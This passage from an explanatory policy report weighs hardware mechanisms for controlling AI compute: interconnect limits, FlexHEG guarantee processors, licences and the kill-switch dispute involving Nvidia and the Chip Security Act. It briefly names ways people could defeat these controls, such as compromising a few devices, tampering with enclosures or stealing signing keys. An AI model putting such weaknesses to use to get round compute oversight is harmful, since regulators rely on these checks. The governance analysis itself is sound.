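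Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors with access to a datacentre could impose such a limit with small changes to existing equipment and without seeing the operator's code. Ansari also thinks that limits outside the chip are fairly close to use, but calls limits built into the chip speculative. A fixed pod is awkward because chips break and the operator needs a secure way to replace them. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromised a few devices might be able to connect whole clusters, whereas getting round a licence means tampering with every chip.

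The limit will become less useful if developers learn to train with less communication. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The limit also doesn't stop anyone from running a dangerous model, since it is designed not to restrict inference.

### Checking rules inside a sealed enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would let governments agree on the rules later and change them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed enclosure that contains an AI chip, its memory and a second chip, the guarantee processor. Depending on the design, the guarantee processor has access to the instructions and data going in and out of the AI chip. It can sign statements about the work for an outside verifier and block operations that break a rule.

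Suppose a rule forbids any job from exceeding 10^26 FLOP without approval. The guarantee processors on all the linked chips identify one another, add up the job's total and block further work once it reaches the limit. At a site the size of Colossus 2, this would stop a two-day run at the limit, even if no regulator knew about the run.

If someone opens the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the chip's secret keys, so the chip can no longer sign anything a verifier would accept. Designers could also have the enclosure destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it. That would make tampering expensive, but a faulty sensor could destroy an honest owner's $30,000 chip.

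*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building the parts into new chips, adding them to existing ones, and changing only firmware or software. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be, and say strong protection against physical attack could take several years. Both estimates could be right, because building a working device is much easier than building one that a state laboratory can't open.

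Nobody yet knows how much a guarantee processor would slow down the AI chip. The checks are easier to protect in one processor than in thousands of separate blocks, but a single flaw in that processor could defeat them all.

FlexHEG can enforce only rules that a processor can check. Counting operations is fairly easy, and the processor might also confirm that a developer ran a required safety test. But the processor can't reliably determine whether a user's chemistry question is part of a plan to poison someone. FlexHEG also can't enforce rules on chips outside the scheme, such as those in a hidden cluster of ordinary chips.

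### Where a built-in limit is worth its cost

A built-in limit costs something on every chip that has it, even if no one tries to misuse the chip. If a limit slowed all 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 by 1%, the lost computing would be worth about $4.6 billion a year at Spheron's price. The same slowdown on 100,000 chips in countries with a high risk of smuggling would cost about $23 million a year.

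Limits that work without detection are worth their drawbacks when misuse is expensive to detect or faster than any response, and when someone can describe it in advance precisely enough for a machine to check. Smuggling meets both conditions, because investigations take years and a chip can follow a simple rule not to work without a licence. Very large, fast training runs also meet them, because they can finish before a government responds and a processor can count operations. Copying a model's weights is also too fast for most responses, but a limit on outgoing data at the edge of the site can slow it down without new AI chips.

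A 90-day run on rented chips is a weaker case for limits. The provider can notice the run within a day and suspend the customer, so a new chip feature would add little unless the government distrusted the provider. Limits don't suit small jobs run with a stolen credential. These jobs are hard to detect, but a rule that blocked them would also block the customer's own work.

### The dispute over kill switches

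A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), Nvidia denies that its chips have one and argues that they never should. It says that a built-in switch would be a "gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure in equipment such as medical scanners and air-traffic systems. It compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia accepts optional software that the customer controls.

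The company cites the example of the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for the authorities. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government eventually abandoned it. It is a fair warning that a mechanism built for one trusted party can help others. But a licence differs from a remote off command, because a hacker who stole the regulator's signing key could use it to keep smuggled chips running, but not to shut down everyone else's.

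The hacker could still attack the renewal service. If the service stayed down for longer than the stored licences lasted, honest owners' chips would stop too. Longer licences and several independent issuers would reduce this risk, but longer licences would also let smuggled chips run for longer. Remotely adjustable limits on traffic may be riskier, and O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question whether designers can build them without creating new weaknesses.

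Suspicion alone can damage customers' trust in a chipmaker. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip it sold in China. TRT World (2025) reports that the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking on exported chips, and said US experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. It demanded an explanation and supporting documents. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors for remote access or control. China also had a commercial reason to raise doubts, since it wants its own industry to replace Nvidia. But Nvidia can't easily prove that its chips have no remote off switch, and a law requiring one would confirm the accusation.

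The Chip Security Act is meant to avoid this. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed adding the Act to the annual defence bill. The June text says that nothing in it directs the government to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would disable a chip outside a permitted area.) The Act would therefore help the government learn that a chip had moved, but people would still have to respond.

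This clause limits what the Act requires, but it doesn't forbid Nvidia from building a kill switch, and the text leaves the government's other legal powers untouched. *The Chip Security Act*, which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote in support of the bill, goes too far in describing the clause as an explicit ban on kill switches. Critics had some reason to worry about the earlier bill, which, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, would have had officials assess further mechanisms, including reduced performance and kill switches. The June text still requires yearly assessments of ways to prevent unauthorised use, though officials would also have to consider whether each method creates new vulnerabilities.

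Eastland reports that the Act changed very little in the final negotiations over the defence bill, so the clause may well survive.

Supporters also argue that, unlike the Clipper Chip, location checks read no customer data and can run as a software update. This is a good defence of location checks, but it doesn't apply to licences, which control whether a chip works, or to FlexHEG, whose guarantee processor inspects the work itself.

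### Who holds the keys

Whoever issues licences can refuse them for bad reasons. A government could cut off a foreign country during a trade dispute, or a domestic company that had criticised it. O'Gara and colleagues warn that carelessly designed mechanisms could increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities.

A chipmaker could abuse the keys too. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that companies might welcome these mechanisms to enforce their terms of service, for instance against customers who buy cheaper gaming chips and connect them for AI training. Such enforcement would help Nvidia charge more for datacentre chips, which has nothing to do with safety.

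One reply is that buyers may prefer a licensed chip to a ban on sales to their country. This reply is weaker for buyers who can get a Huawei chip instead.

Sharing the keys would reduce the risk of abuse. Suppose five governments hold keys and a licence needs three signatures. No single government could then shut down another's chips, because at least three would have to refuse to sign. But any three could license a training run that the other two consider dangerous. If all five had to sign, any one of them could block a dangerous run, but it could also shut down everyone's chips by refusing to renew the licence. Ansari notes that researchers have proposed shared control of this kind but nobody has designed it in detail.
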